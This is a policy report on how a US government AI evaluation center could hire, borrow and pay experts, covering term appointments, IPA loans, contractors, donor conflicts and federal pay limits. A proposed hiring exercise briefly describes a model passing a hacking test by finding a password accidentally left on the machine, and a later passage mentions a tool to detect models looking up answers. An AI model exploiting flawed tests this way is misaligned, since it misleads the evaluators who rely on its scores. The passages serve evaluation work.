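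Term employees do not automatically become permanent. They do not gain *competitive status*, which lets permanent staff apply for jobs that are closed to the public. A 2014 study by IDA, a nonprofit research organization, noted that some agencies have special powers to convert term employees without competition. Other agencies can use direct hire to move a term employee into a permanent job, but they have to publish a notice first, and the employee then applies alongside everyone else.

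A term employee who leaves early can return to the same agency without competition and serve the rest of the original limit, which could be especially useful for people who move between government and industry. For example, an evaluator could work at the center for two years, spend a year at an AI company and come back for another two. The ethics office would have to review the evaluator's finances again.

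### When a fixed term suits evaluation work

A fixed term makes sense when the work or the money will run out. The center's loan from the Technology Modernization Fund covers only two years, so NIST would take a risk by using it to pay permanent staff. Terms also suit researchers who want to spend a few years in government and then return to industry. When OPM created the ten-year terms, it said that technical work is often project-based, that people in these fields change employers more often, and that longer terms would let agencies use their own employees for work they had relied on contractors to do.

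The disadvantage is that the center regularly loses people who know how its tests work. Suppose an engineer decides in 2026 that a model passes a hacking task if it gains access to a computer, even if it never finds the target file. In 2030 a new team scores the same task more strictly, and models' scores fall. If the engineer has left and nobody wrote down the earlier rule, the team may report a decline in hacking ability that never happened. The center can just as easily lose knowledge of how a developer's systems behave or whom to call there when a test fails.

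The wait for a clearance makes short terms less attractive. Someone who waits a year for TS/SCI access can do at most three years of classified work in a four-year term, and at most one year in a two-year term.

The center should keep permanent jobs for the people who maintain its testing software, look after past results and manage relations with developers. It can use term appointments for researchers who develop new tests. It should also spread out the end dates, because ten engineers who start four-year terms in the same month will all reach the limit together. Ideally, a replacement should start several months before a term ends, so the center has to pay two people during the overlap.

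### How long hiring takes and where it stalls

Federal agencies take an average of 87 days to hire someone, according to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. This average covers all kinds of hiring, so it doesn't show how much time direct hire saves. LawAI found that supposedly quick routes, such as loans from other employers, expert appointments and excepted appointments under Schedule A, routinely take three to six months. Even the fastest of these take about as long as the average federal hire. One possible reason is that specialists have more complicated conflicts of interest and clearance problems than most recruits.

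Direct hire probably saves weeks rather than months. It removes the ranking of applicants, but they still need time to respond to the notice. CAISI's February 2026 notice was open for 20 days, and the December 2025 notice in NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* was open for 25. Reviewers then have to read the résumés, and the manager has to interview candidates. The ethics review and background investigation take as long as they would under any other hiring authority.

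Direct hire also cannot help an agency that lacks permission to fill the job. President Trump froze most civilian hiring in January 2025. In October 2025 he replaced the freeze with Executive Order 14356, which required agencies to set up committees of senior officials to approve filling vacancies, with exceptions for national security and some other areas. A manager could make a good case for an exception when recruiting someone to test models' hacking abilities, but would find it harder when recruiting someone to study how office workers use AI. The manager should settle this before publishing the job notice, because a strong candidate may accept another job while the committee considers the request.

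LawAI found that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate AI specialists quickly. A screener might reject someone with two years of experience in "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) because the job notice asked for experience with "vulnerabilities". The same screener might accept someone who copied the notice's wording into a résumé. Ordinary competitive hiring has this problem too, but direct hire has no later ranking to catch the mistake.

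### New hiring rules and tests by subject experts

OPM's changes to the ordinary hiring process in 2025 and 2026 have made direct hire less distinctive. Under the old "rule of three", managers generally had to choose from the top three candidates. The replacement lets agencies consider more people, and OPM issued guidance on it in January 2026 (Bogardus, 2026, *Trump admin releases guidance on hiring feds*). NIST calls the new approach the "Rule of Many". It sorts qualified applicants into quality groups, allows any number of them to be referred, and applies veterans' preference within the groups when required. A manager who wants a ranked list and is willing to apply veterans' preference may now find ordinary competition good enough.

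OPM's 2025 Merit Hiring Plan also introduced short essay questions. CAISI's notices had four, and applicants had to certify that they had not used a consultant or an AI model to write the answers. The answers are optional and unscored. But according to NIST's *Understanding Assessments in the Federal Hiring Process*, officials may read them later to judge how well an applicant communicates and whether the applicant's views fit the agency's "mission priorities".

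Most jobs at NIST also require *USA Hire*, a set of online OPM tests covering reasoning, reading, judgment and work style. The tests may identify people who think clearly, but they don't show whether someone can build an AI evaluation. Applicants typically have up to 48 hours to finish after the notice closes or they receive a personal link, and those who miss the deadline may drop out of consideration. Managers should warn candidates about this, because a busy engineer could easily overlook the email.

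To assess technical applicants, an agency needs *subject experts*, employees who do similar work. At NIST, they can compare résumés with the experience that the job notice requires. After the personnel office refers applicants, the hiring official can also use structured interviews, writing samples and practical exercises. Congress encouraged this approach in the Chance to Compete Act of 2024, which amended the same section of law that allows direct hire and lets agencies use subject experts to design and run technical tests.

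A good exercise for an evaluator would resemble the job, so that someone who has only memorized the right vocabulary would struggle. For example, applicants could receive the record of a model's attempt at a hacking task. The model gave the correct password, but the record shows that it found the password in a file the test's designers had left on the computer by mistake. Applicants would have 90 minutes to decide whether the model should pass, to repair the test, and to explain the problem to an official with no technical background. Two evaluators would then score each answer separately, using criteria they had agreed on beforehand.

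Such a test takes the experts' time, so the hiring official could first use the résumé reviews to cut a long list to perhaps 15 people. NIST describes its assessment requirements in the vacancy notice, so the team has to plan the test before it advertises the job.

Agencies could also share the work of hiring. In 2026, OPM used a *shared certificate*, a common list of qualified candidates, to let several agencies hire project managers from one pool for a year, according to FEDmanager's *OPM Launches Hiring Push for Certain Workers as Agencies Continue Workforce Streamlining*. The goal was about 250 hires. A similar list for AI evaluators would let one panel of experts test each candidate once on behalf of several agencies. Smaller teams would benefit most, since they may not yet employ anyone who could judge the answers.

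## Borrowing experts from universities, nonprofits and companies

Some people an evaluation team needs will not take a regular federal job, even for a fixed term. A professor may not want to give up tenure, and an engineer at an AI company may be willing to help for nine months but not to resign. The center can borrow such people, appoint them for a short time or pay for their work through a contract.

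The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) compared the main hiring routes to see how quickly the government could bring in AI experts during a crisis. Most of its findings also apply to ordinary projects. The table combines this comparison with the limits in federal regulations and adds contractors.

| Route | Who is eligible | Who pays | Barred work | Longest stay | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
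| IPA assignment | Staff of universities, research centers, some nonprofits, and state, local and tribal governments | Negotiable | Supervising federal employees | Two years, plus two | Usually three to six months |
| Expert or consultant | Anyone with the expertise | Agency, unless the expert waives pay | Regular employees' work, covering shortages, supervision | Two years if more than half-time; otherwise renewable | Depends on internal review |
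| Schedule A: critical need | Anyone qualified | Agency | Few limits | 60 days in 12 months | Possibly days or weeks |
| Schedule A: faculty | College and university faculty | Agency | Anything not scientific, professional or analytical | 130 working days a year | Weeks or months |
| Schedule A: industry exchange | People in a program the agency sets up | Agency | Depends on the program | Four years | Longer, if the program is new |
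| Contractor | Firms, nonprofits or individuals | Agency, through the contract | Inherently governmental work, directing federal employees | Depends on the contract | Weeks under an existing contract, months or more for a new one |

### Loans under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

An *IPA assignment* is a temporary loan of an employee to a federal agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Companies, including public benefit corporations, cannot lend staff this way. LawAI considers OpenAI's position unclear because OpenAI has both nonprofit and for-profit parts, so eligibility might depend on which part employs the person. Independent researchers are also ineligible because they have no employer to lend them.

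An expert must have worked for the lending organization for at least 90 days in a career position before going on loan. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* guidance excludes students who work as research or teaching assistants, so a doctoral student who built a well-known AI benchmark could not come on loan, although the student's professor could.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* sets an extra requirement for nonprofits: one of their main functions must be to provide services such as research or advice to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The borrowing agency checks this against the nonprofit's founding documents and tax status. LawAI lists METR, which evaluates models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research as AI safety nonprofits that are likely to qualify. A nonprofit that works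 almost entirely for AI companies might find it harder to qualify.

A nonprofit's certification is permanent, and other agencies can accept it. But a nonprofit can't get certified until it has a particular person to lend, so the first person it lends is likely to take the longest to place.

An agency can borrow an expert by detail or by appointment. On a detail, the person stays on the lending organization's payroll, and the agency reimburses all, some or none of the cost. On an appointment, the person becomes a federal employee for the length of the loan, and the agency pays them directly at the federal rate. A detail usually suits well-paid researchers better because their normal salary continues. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that all four agencies it examined used only details.

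OPM advises that whichever side benefits more should pay more, but the two sides can agree on a different split. In GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), NASA officials said that some universities could not afford to share the cost. Officials at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency said that their own agency's salary limits were one of the biggest barriers.

People on loan can do the same technical work as regular staff. They can lead projects, assign work and set deadlines, but they can't rate, discipline or reward federal employees. Agencies used to differ on how much supervision to allow. GAO found that NASA let borrowed staff manage their subordinates' performance, while the General Services Administration (GSA) did not let them supervise anyone. OPM's written guidance at the time allowed supervision in general terms, and its current guidance is stricter. A borrowed biologist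 could therefore lead the design of a new test at the center, but a federal manager would have to write the team's annual reviews.

An assignment can last up to two years and be extended by up to two more. After four continuous years, the expert must return to their home organization for at least 12 months before another assignment. Either side can end the assignment at any time, and it ends automatically if the expert leaves the home organization. LawAI warns that home organizations may recall their experts during a crisis, when they need them too.

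Arranging a loan typically takes three to six months and can take a year. Yet officials at the four agencies told GAO that loans were quicker and easier than hiring full-time staff or contractors. This may be partly because the agencies mostly borrowed people they already knew, without advertising, though they still had to negotiate an agreement and vet the person. The center could save time by reusing a standard agreement with a few universities.

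Agencies rarely use these loans. In each year GAO studied, borrowed staff made up less than 1 percent of the civilian workforce at each of the four agencies. A small team can use loans much more. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a GSA team that tests what works in government programs, has borrowed evaluators, data scientists and other specialists from dozens of universities and nonprofits.

### Expert and consultant appointments

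Section 3109 of title 5 of the US Code lets agencies appoint outside experts and consultants for temporary or occasional work if Congress has authorized them to use the section, as it has for nearly all agencies. The person's current employer does not matter, so an engineer at an AI company and an independent researcher are both eligible.

A *consultant* gives advice, while an *expert* carries out specialized work. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) gives a computer scientist who adapts advanced methods to develop a complex software system as an example of an expert. Both are federal employees, and neither can supervise staff or make final policy decisions, though an expert can lead the project the agency hired them for.

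The biggest obstacle for an evaluation team is that experts and consultants cannot do regular employees' work or fill in when the agency is short of staff. GSA's *Appointment of Consultants to FACA* also rules out appointing someone only because the agency expects to give that person a career job later. The center's regular employees already design and run AI tests, so it could not appoint an expert just to run more of them. It could appoint one to build a kind of test that nobody there knows how to build, but the appointment would be hard to defend if the expert then spent six months running that test alongside regular staff.

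The cap on experts' pay is low. According to OPM's *Expert and Consultant Pay*, an expert generally cannot earn more per day than the base rate for GS-15, step 10, excluding locality pay. In 2025 that rate was about $163,000 a year, or about $625 a day (OPM divides the annual rate by 2,087 hours and multiplies by eight). Experts can also waive pay in writing beforehand, and LawAI points out that unpaid experts can continue to draw a salary from their outside employer.

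Experts who work only when called can serve indefinitely. Others are appointed for up to a year at a time. They can be reappointed repeatedly unless they work more than 1,040 hours a year, or about half-time, in which case they can normally serve for only two years.

Agencies can recruit experts informally, but they must have controls to keep each appointment within the rules. The Federal Trade Commission's inspector general found that the agency had no documented process for recruiting its unpaid experts and recommended a written agreement for each one. Reviewers have less reason to send back a project description if the manager makes it precise at the start.

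### The Schedule A provisions

Schedule A is a set of excepted-service authorities for jobs that are impractical to fill through the usual competitive procedures. Three of the authorities in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Excepted Service* rules could help an evaluation team.

- *Critical need.* An agency can appoint someone for 30 days and extend the appointment by another 30. It can also use this provision to fill a longer-term job temporarily while it completes clearances or other procedures. If the center urgently needed a new recruit for unclassified work, this could provide up to two months of help before the regular appointment was ready.
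- *Faculty.* Members of an accredited college or university's faculty can do scientific, professional or analytical work for up to 130 working days a year. The agency does not need an agreement with the university, as it would for a loan.
- *Industry exchange.* An agency can set up a fellowship or exchange program that brings in experienced people from companies for up to four years. It has to write the program's criteria first.

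These provisions all allow work that regular employees also do, so they are more useful than an expert appointment for running evaluations. But the agency generally has to pay a General Schedule salary, and it can't share the cost with an outside employer or accept unpaid work. OPM can also create new Schedule A authorities without waiting for Congress, which LawAI considers another advantage.

### Guest researchers, associates and nonprofit partners

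In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to contact the center. Besides federal jobs, it mentioned guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits, but it did not explain the terms of either. A prospective guest should ask who will pay, who will own the results and whether they can publish. A guest who wants to work with unreleased models should also ask whether the developers' agreements with the center allow it.

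*Research associateships* have clearer rules. The National Research Council refers candidates to agencies through the program that the Applied Systems team takes part in. A Schedule A provision covers these associates, who must have a doctorate. They can serve for up to two years if their first year's research is evaluated as satisfactory. This could suit a recent PhD who wants to study how to measure AI's effects in real workplaces, but it would not help a manager who needs someone between application rounds.

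In a *nonprofit collaboration*, nobody has to change jobs. For example, the center and a nonprofit could each run the same public benchmark and compare their scoring. This avoids most personnel paperwork, but the nonprofit's staff do not get the access federal employees have.

### Contractors

An outside specialist can work for the government as a contractor or as an appointed federal employee, but not as both at once, according to the American Bar Association's *Section 3109 as Statutory Authority*. If an agency treats a contractor's staff like its own employees, the arrangement may become a *personal services contract*, which requires specific permission from Congress. When it uses a contractor, the center should therefore order a defined product or service, such as a working test with documentation, and let the contractor manage its own staff.

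Contractors cannot perform *inherently governmental* work, which means exercising discretion or making value judgments on the government's behalf. They can gather information and give advice. For example, a contractor can run 200 hacking tasks on a new model, report that it solved 140, and explain which results look unreliable. A federal employee has to decide what the government concludes about the model and what it asks the developer to do.

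This separation can fail if nobody in the agency understands the contractor's work well enough to question it, because the center then depends on the contractor's judgment. Federal policy requires agencies to keep enough expertise in-house to evaluate contractors' work and develop alternatives. For an evaluation team, that means at least one employee who can read the test records and rerun the code.

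Contracting is fast only if the agency has prepared for it. LawAI reports that choosing a vendor under the normal rules can take up to two years. An agency can instead set up a contract in advance that leaves the quantity of work open, then place orders as needs arise. Setting up the contract generally takes several months or more, but each order takes weeks, or at most a month or two. The government already has a broad contract like this for information technology, Alliant 2, but LawAI doubts that it covers the skills an AI emergency would require.

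Most of the conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees do not apply to a contractor's staff. The agency must still watch for conflicts involving the contractor itself, such as when a company uses one contract to gain an unfair advantage in winning the next.

### Three people for nine months

Suppose the center wants a university researcher, a nonprofit evaluator and an AI company engineer to each work full-time for nine months, or about 195 working days before subtracting holidays and leave.

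*The university researcher* should come on an IPA detail, because the university needs no certification and the professor keeps tenure and the normal salary. The Schedule A faculty provision would run out after 130 days, or about six months of full-time work. It would work if the professor came three days a week, since 39 weeks at that rate is only 117 days, and it would avoid negotiating loan terms with the university. In either case, the manager should begin at least six months before the project starts, and ideally before the university assigns the next year's teaching.

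*The nonprofit evaluator* should also come on an IPA detail, if the nonprofit qualifies. The manager should first ask whether another agency has already certified it. If not, the nonprofit can collect the documents for certification while the two sides negotiate the salary. The evaluator could not take part in decisions that affect the nonprofit's finances, such as whether the center gives it a contract. Ethics officials would also need to know whether AI developers pay the nonprofit to test their models. If the nonprofit could not be certified, the center could hire it as a contractor to deliver a finished test.

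*The AI company engineer* is the hardest to place because every route has a serious drawback. A company cannot lend staff under the IPA, and the critical-need provision lasts only 60 days. An industry exchange would allow nine months of ordinary evaluation work, but creating a program for one person is a lot of work. The engineer would also earn a General Schedule salary, and the company generally couldn't make up the difference. A nine-month full-time job is too long for special government employee status, which relaxes some ethics rules for people who serve at most 130 days a year.

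The government already has one exchange with industry, the US Tech Force, but it fits this case poorly. Defense One (2025) reported that the program planned to place about 1,000 technologists in agencies for two years each, some of them on leave from companies. It hires under Schedule A. Partner companies can nominate employees for temporary service, according to OPM. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* counts roughly 30 of these partners, including OpenAI and xAI. To use the program, the center would have to accept a much longer stay or negotiate an exception.

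The Tech Force has also revived concerns about divided loyalty. The Justice Department has allowed members on leave to keep unvested company stock, according to Briefly's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, objected that such recruits may still be "beholden to an outside employer". Fortune (2026) reported that OPM director Scott Kupor has promised safeguards against conflicts of interest.

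The engineer would face the same difficulty however the center brought them in. Federal criminal law bars government employees from working on matters that directly and predictably affect their outside employer's finances. The engineer could not test the company's own models, and ethics officials might also rule out tests of its rivals' models. Hiring the company as a contractor would be worse, because the center would be paying a developer to help test its own industry.

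For a nine-month stay, the best option is probably an expert appointment with one narrow project. The engineer could build a tool that detects when a model has looked up an answer instead of solving the task, provided the center's staff do not already do this work. At the 2025 rate, the center could pay up to about $122,000 for the nine months. It could legally let the company pay instead, but then a developer would be paying someone inside the office that tests its models. If the center wants another person to run evaluations, the engineer should resign from the company and apply for a term appointment.

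### The dispute over donors and loaned staff

Critics of IPA loans worry that donors can influence policy by funding the organizations that lend staff. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) examined one such loan using records from a Freedom of Information Act request. Jason Matheny, a senior official in the Biden White House, had been the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He used an IPA assignment to bring in Benjamin Buchanan, who ran a CSET project on cybersecurity and AI, to work on AI policy.

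At the time, almost all of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's main funders were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In early 2021, Moskovitz was also a major investor in the first funding round of the AI developer Anthropic. Buchanan later helped design limits on advanced chip exports to China, and Anthropic urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep them.

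Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had made a broader complaint in letters to agencies in 2024. He argued that AI fellows might be "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people", and that large AI companies were using the fellows to promote rules that would hurt competitors.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had broken no laws or ethics rules and had taken direction only from Biden and senior White House officials. He added that Congress had created the IPA to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts. The newspaper asked Matheny for comment through RAND, the research organization he now leads, but the article includes no reply. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

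The documents do not show that a donor directed Buchanan's work. Georgetown paid his salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers paid for his time in the White House. Anthropic's support for export controls in 2025 is weak evidence of influence over an adviser who entered government four years earlier. The Washington Examiner itself acknowledges that donors often fund people who already agree with them. But if one foundation pays for much of the research in a field, the experts available for loan may mostly share its views, even if each acts independently.

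Some safeguards already apply to borrowed staff. The Office of Government Ethics' *Publication of Final Rule to Clarify the Status of IPA Detailees* (2006) confirms that the federal standards of conduct cover people on IPA details. The criminal conflict-of-interest laws cover them too, and some must file financial disclosure reports. After the loan ends, they face restrictions on representing others before the government in matters they worked on. Energy Department officials told GAO that these restrictions had led some candidates to decline.

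OPM says borrowed staff cannot work on matters in which they, their immediate family, a partner or an organization they are connected with has a financial interest. That list does not mention the investments of a donor to the lending organization. Enforcement of the rules has been uneven. GAO noted that an inspector general told the National Science Foundation in 2017 to improve its conflict-of-interest controls for borrowed staff. GAO also found that OPM lacked complete data on how often agencies used the program.

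The Energy Department has a stricter rule for its own laboratories. Its *PF 2026-13 Contractor Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) and Detail Assignments Approval* (2025) requires the Secretary's office to approve every loan of laboratory staff to the White House or Congress, and any loan to another agency if the laboratory pays more than 20 percent of the cost. The center would need that approval to borrow a weapons scientist whose laboratory covered half the salary.

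The center should reimburse the full salary of any borrowed evaluator who tests developers' models, even though free loans appeal to offices with small budgets. It should also ask nonprofit lenders whether their largest donors hold stakes in those developers, and give the answers to its ethics officials before the loan begins.

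## Setting pay against industry salaries

Senior engineers who leave an AI company to join the center usually take a large pay cut, because the center pays federal salaries. Agencies can narrow the gap with bonuses and special pay authorities, but they can rarely close it because Congress limits both salaries and the total amount most employees can receive in a year.

### How a General Schedule salary works

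A General Schedule salary depends on the job's grade, the employee's step within that grade and *locality pay*, a percentage that varies by region. New employees normally start at step 1, but an agency can start someone at a higher step if they have superior qualifications or meet a special need.

The 2026 base salary for a GS-14 job at step 1 is $107,446, according to the Federal Register's *Adjustments of Certain Rates of Pay* (2025). Locality pay in Washington adds 33.94 percent, bringing it to $143,913. Base rates rose by only 1 percent in 2026, and locality percentages stayed at their 2025 levels, according to OPM's *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*.

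The ceiling comes from the Executive Schedule, a five-level pay scale for cabinet secretaries and other senior officials. A General Schedule salary, including locality pay, cannot exceed Level IV of that scale, which is $197,200 in 2026. In Washington, everyone at GS-15 step 6 or above earns that amount. Without the ceiling, an employee at step 10 would earn about $220,000. Locality pay is higher in San Francisco, where the center has its other office, but the ceiling is the same, so the most senior staff get nothing extra for living in a more expensive city.

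### NIST's pay bands

NIST's scientific and engineering career path, ZP, has five pay bands. In the pay tables that NIST (2026) publishes for Washington, the bands that matter most to an evaluation team are these, with locality pay included:

| Band | Matching GS grades | Salary range in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ZP-III | 11–12 | $85,447–$133,142 |
| ZP-IV | 13–14 | $121,785–$187,093 |
| ZP-V | 15 | $169,279–$197,200 |

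NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026), the February notice for the Agent Security team, offered $121,785 to $197,200, from the bottom of band IV to the top of band V. An applicant who qualified only for band IV could earn at most $187,093.

NIST has more freedom to set pay within a band than other agencies have within a grade. Its pay plan (Federal Register, 1997) lets it set a new employee's salary flexibly within the band, especially for scientific and engineering jobs that are hard to fill. Later raises depend on performance reviews instead of steps. Two engineers in band IV with similar duties could start $60,000 apart, so candidates should negotiate before they accept.

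Supervisors can earn up to 6 percent more than the normal top of their band, but not more than Level IV. A band V engineer who already earns $197,200 would get no raise for taking over a team.

The 1986 law behind NIST's pay system called for surveys comparing NIST's pay with the private sector's. The law also let the director raise the pay bands to close a gap if NIST had the money, but never above Level IV. The 1997 plan nonetheless set the top of each band to match General Schedule pay. On paper, the law leaves some room to raise band III and most of band IV, but none at the top of band V.

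### What AI developers pay

Industry pay is harder to establish. Mahmood puts the median industry software engineer's pay at over $500,000, citing the Anthropic page of Levels.fyi, a site where employees report what they earn. Mahmood also mentions a reported $1.5 billion offer from Meta, but an offer that large doesn't show what an ordinary evaluator could earn elsewhere.

The $500,000 figure is only a rough guide to the pay the center competes with. It covers software engineers in general, not people who build evaluations or do safety research, and it relies on pay that employees choose to report. Levels.fyi also adds salary, stock and bonuses together. Mahmood does not separate them, so the comparison sets total industry pay against federal salary alone.

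A manager can often find the cash part in a developer's job notices, because California requires most employers to include a salary range. These ranges normally leave out stock, so the candidate would have to say how much the company has offered, how long it takes to vest and what happens to it if they leave. Candidates may also value identical offers differently. Someone who expects the company's shares to triple will see a much larger gap with government pay than someone who plans to sell them immediately.

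Nonprofit evaluators such as METR have no stock to offer, so a manager can compare their salaries directly with the government's. A federal offer that is far below a developer's package may be reasonably close to a nonprofit's.

### The tools for paying more

Agencies have several ways to improve an offer. The table gives the main ones, with their limits for 2026.

| Tool | Limit | Who approves |
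|---|---|---|
| Recruitment incentive | 25% of salary for each year of agreed service, up to four years | Agency |
| Recruitment incentive with a waiver | 50% a year, up to 100% of one year's salary in total | Agency |
| Retention incentive | 25% of salary, or 50% with a waiver | Agency, or OPM for the waiver |
| Cash award | $10,000, or $25,000 with OPM's approval | Agency or OPM |
| Student loan repayment | $10,000 a year, $60,000 in total | Agency |
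| Special rate | Salary of $197,200 | OPM |
| Senior scientific position | Salary of $228,000, or $209,600 without a certified appraisal system | OPM allots the position, agency sets the pay |
| Critical position pay | Salary of $253,100, or more with the President's approval | OPM, after consulting the White House budget office |
| NIST critical technical expert | Salary of $292,300, for at most 15 people | Secretary of Commerce |

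Recruitment incentives are the simplest to use. The agency has to decide on the payment before the recruit starts and document why the job would otherwise be hard to fill. According to OPM's *Recruitment Incentives*, an OPM-approved direct hire authority that covers the job can serve as evidence of that difficulty. The government-wide AI authority covers most of the center's software jobs.

The agency can pay the money at the beginning, in installments or at the end. It can also pay someone who has not started yet, once that person has a written offer and signs a service agreement. This could help keep a candidate who faces a long wait for a clearance.

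Recruits who resign early or lose the job for poor performance normally have to repay the part of the payment they have not yet earned. If the agency ends the agreement for its own management reasons, they keep what they have received. A recruit who takes a large upfront payment should ask which rule would apply if the center did not certify them for continued employment after the first year.

Before February 13, 2026, only OPM could approve a recruitment incentive above 25 percent a year. OPM's rule *Recruitment and Relocation Incentive Waivers* (2025) now lets agencies do so themselves if the skills are critical to an important mission or project. Agencies can waive the limit for a whole group of similar jobs. They can also let a supervisor offer any amount within an agreed range, so that a candidate with a competing offer does not have to wait for headquarters.

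The 1997 plan gives NIST its own recruiting and retention allowances of up to $10,000 or 25 percent of salary, whichever is greater. All scientific and engineering jobs are eligible. A manager at the center should ask the personnel office whether the new 50 percent waiver also applies to NIST's pay bands.

*Special rates* are higher salaries that OPM sets for occupations or places where agencies struggle to recruit. NIST can use them to raise the top of a pay band, but only up to the $197,200 ceiling. They could help with early- and mid-career engineers but not with someone already at the top.

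*Student loan repayment* is modest, and it requires at least three years of service. It suits recent graduates best.

### The yearly limit on total pay

Salary and bonuses together cannot exceed a second ceiling in any calendar year. For most employees, this *aggregate limitation* is Level I of the Executive Schedule, or $253,100 in 2026. For senior executives and senior scientists under a certified appraisal system, it is the Vice President's salary, $292,300. Recruitment and retention incentives and cash awards count towards the limit, but student loan repayments do not.

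Employees do not lose pay above the limit. As OPM's *Aggregate Limitation on Pay* explains, their agency holds back the excess and pays it at the start of the next year, and it counts towards that year's limit. If an employee leaves the government, the agency pays any remaining excess after a 30-day break in service.

### A recruit at the ceiling

Suppose the center offers a senior engineer in Washington the maximum salary of $197,200. The engineer also has an offer from Anthropic worth $500,000 a year, roughly the median that Mahmood cites. Assume, for illustration, that $300,000 of this is salary and $200,000 is stock.

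1. *Add the incentive.* A 25 percent recruitment incentive is worth $49,300 a year, which brings the federal offer to $246,500.

2. *Apply the yearly limit.* The total is $6,600 below the $253,100 limit, so the engineer can receive all of it in the same year.

3. *Compute the gap.* Anthropic's offer is still worth $253,500 more, or slightly over twice as much. In cash alone the gap is $53,500, and the rest is stock.

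The incentive cuts the $102,800 cash gap by about half. Federal pay has no equivalent to the stock, and Anthropic could not make up the difference because federal law bars outside employers from supplementing government salaries.

With a four-year service agreement, the incentives would add up to $197,200, equal to one extra year's salary. Ignoring raises, the engineer would earn $986,000 over the four years, compared with $2 million at Anthropic.

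A 50 percent waiver would help this engineer less than it first appears. The incentive would be worth $98,600 for a year, but the engineer's salary leaves room for only $55,900 under the yearly limit. The agency would have to hold back the other $42,700. The waiver does much more for people on lower salaries:

| Salary | Total with 25% | Total with 50% | Amount held back at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
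| $121,785 (bottom of band IV) | $152,231 | $182,678 | None |
| $169,279 (bottom of band V) | $211,599 | $253,919 | $819 |
| $197,200 (ceiling) | $246,500 | $295,800 | $42,700 |

The starting date can also affect how soon the agency can pay the full incentive. An engineer who starts at the ceiling on July 1 earns about $98,600 in salary by the end of December, so the agency could pay the full $98,600 incentive at the start without reaching the limit. A recruit who starts in January would have to wait a year for part of the same payment.

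### Salaries above the normal ceiling

Three of the tools raise the salary itself, but all of them are scarce.

*Senior scientific positions* must involve high-level research, so one might suit the scientist who designs the center's test methods but not an engineer who maintains its software. They have the same salary range as senior executive positions, up to $228,000 if the agency has a certified appraisal system. Their higher limit on total pay also leaves room for bonuses. A 25 percent incentive on the maximum salary would add $57,000, bringing the total to $285,000.

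Critical position pay is for jobs that need an extremely high level of expertise and are critical to an important agency mission. An agency can use it only to the extent needed to recruit or keep someone exceptionally well qualified, according to OPM's *Critical Position Pay*. The law allows at most 800 such positions across the government at a time.

New rules for critical position pay authority took effect on August 26, 2026. The old rules generally limited salaries to Level II of the Executive Schedule, now $228,000, and allowed Level I only in exceptional circumstances. NAGE, a union of government employees, notes that OPM has removed the requirements that limited the authority to "rare" or "exceptional" circumstances. OPM has also issued a request template and a model service agreement, and its *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026) urges agencies to identify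 suitable jobs.

Critical position pay would at first add little for the engineer in the example. A salary at Level I would reach the yearly limit, leaving no room for an incentive, so the engineer would receive $253,100, only $6,600 more than the ordinary salary with a 25 percent incentive. But the higher salary would continue after a recruitment incentive had ended.

The most generous option is to appoint staff as *critical technical experts*, which NIST already has the authority to do. Section 275 of title 15 of the US Code lets the Secretary of Commerce appoint scientific, engineering and professional staff outside the usual rules on hiring and pay. Their salary can match the Vice President's, which is $292,300. At that salary, the engineer would still earn $207,700 less than at Anthropic, but the pay would almost match the salary part of Anthropic's offer.

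The center would have to share these 15 places with the rest of NIST, and the authority expires in August 2027. The Agent Security notice listed a top salary of $197,200, so it did not use the authority. Filling all 15 places at the maximum would cost about $1.4 million a year more than paying the same people at the normal ceiling, or nearly a tenth of the center's estimated 2026 budget. A manager who wants to use the authority should apply for a place soon and ask what would happen to the salary after the authority expires.

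### Agencies with more generous rules

Congress has let other agencies pay more when ordinary salaries fell too far behind. Doctors at the Veterans Health Administration can receive market pay and performance pay on top of their base salary. The Pentagon can hire a limited number of "highly qualified experts" outside the usual pay ranges. The Energy Department's special hiring authority for science staff allows extra payments of up to $25,000 a year, but limits appointments to three years unless another law allows more.

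These arrangements are precedents for paying AI evaluators more, but they are weak evidence that higher pay would solve the center's hiring problems. Doctors can compare a government hospital with a private one fairly directly, whereas an AI engineer who moves to the center gives up stock as well as salary, and perhaps access to the newest models and large amounts of computing power.

### How far pay explains recruitment

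Pay almost certainly deters some candidates. OPM acknowledges in *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026) that even a Level I salary has not kept pace with what the private sector pays for certain exceptional skills. An engineer with a mortgage near San Francisco might turn down a government job that would halve their income.

But many technologists are willing to consider government work at government pay. According to Mahmood, the US Tech Force received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month for about 1,000 places. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because filling in a form takes little effort. The total does not measure how many of them could build a hacking test or would turn down a developer's offer to do it.

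Agencies have also rarely used some of their strongest pay tools. Between 2005 and late 2025, OPM approved only 15 waivers for larger recruitment incentives, at six agencies. Government Executive (2025) reported that these and 11 similar waivers for relocation covered healthcare, cybersecurity and other critical work. The Science & Technology Policy Institute found that, as of 2011, agencies had filled only three of the 800 positions for which the law allowed critical position pay.

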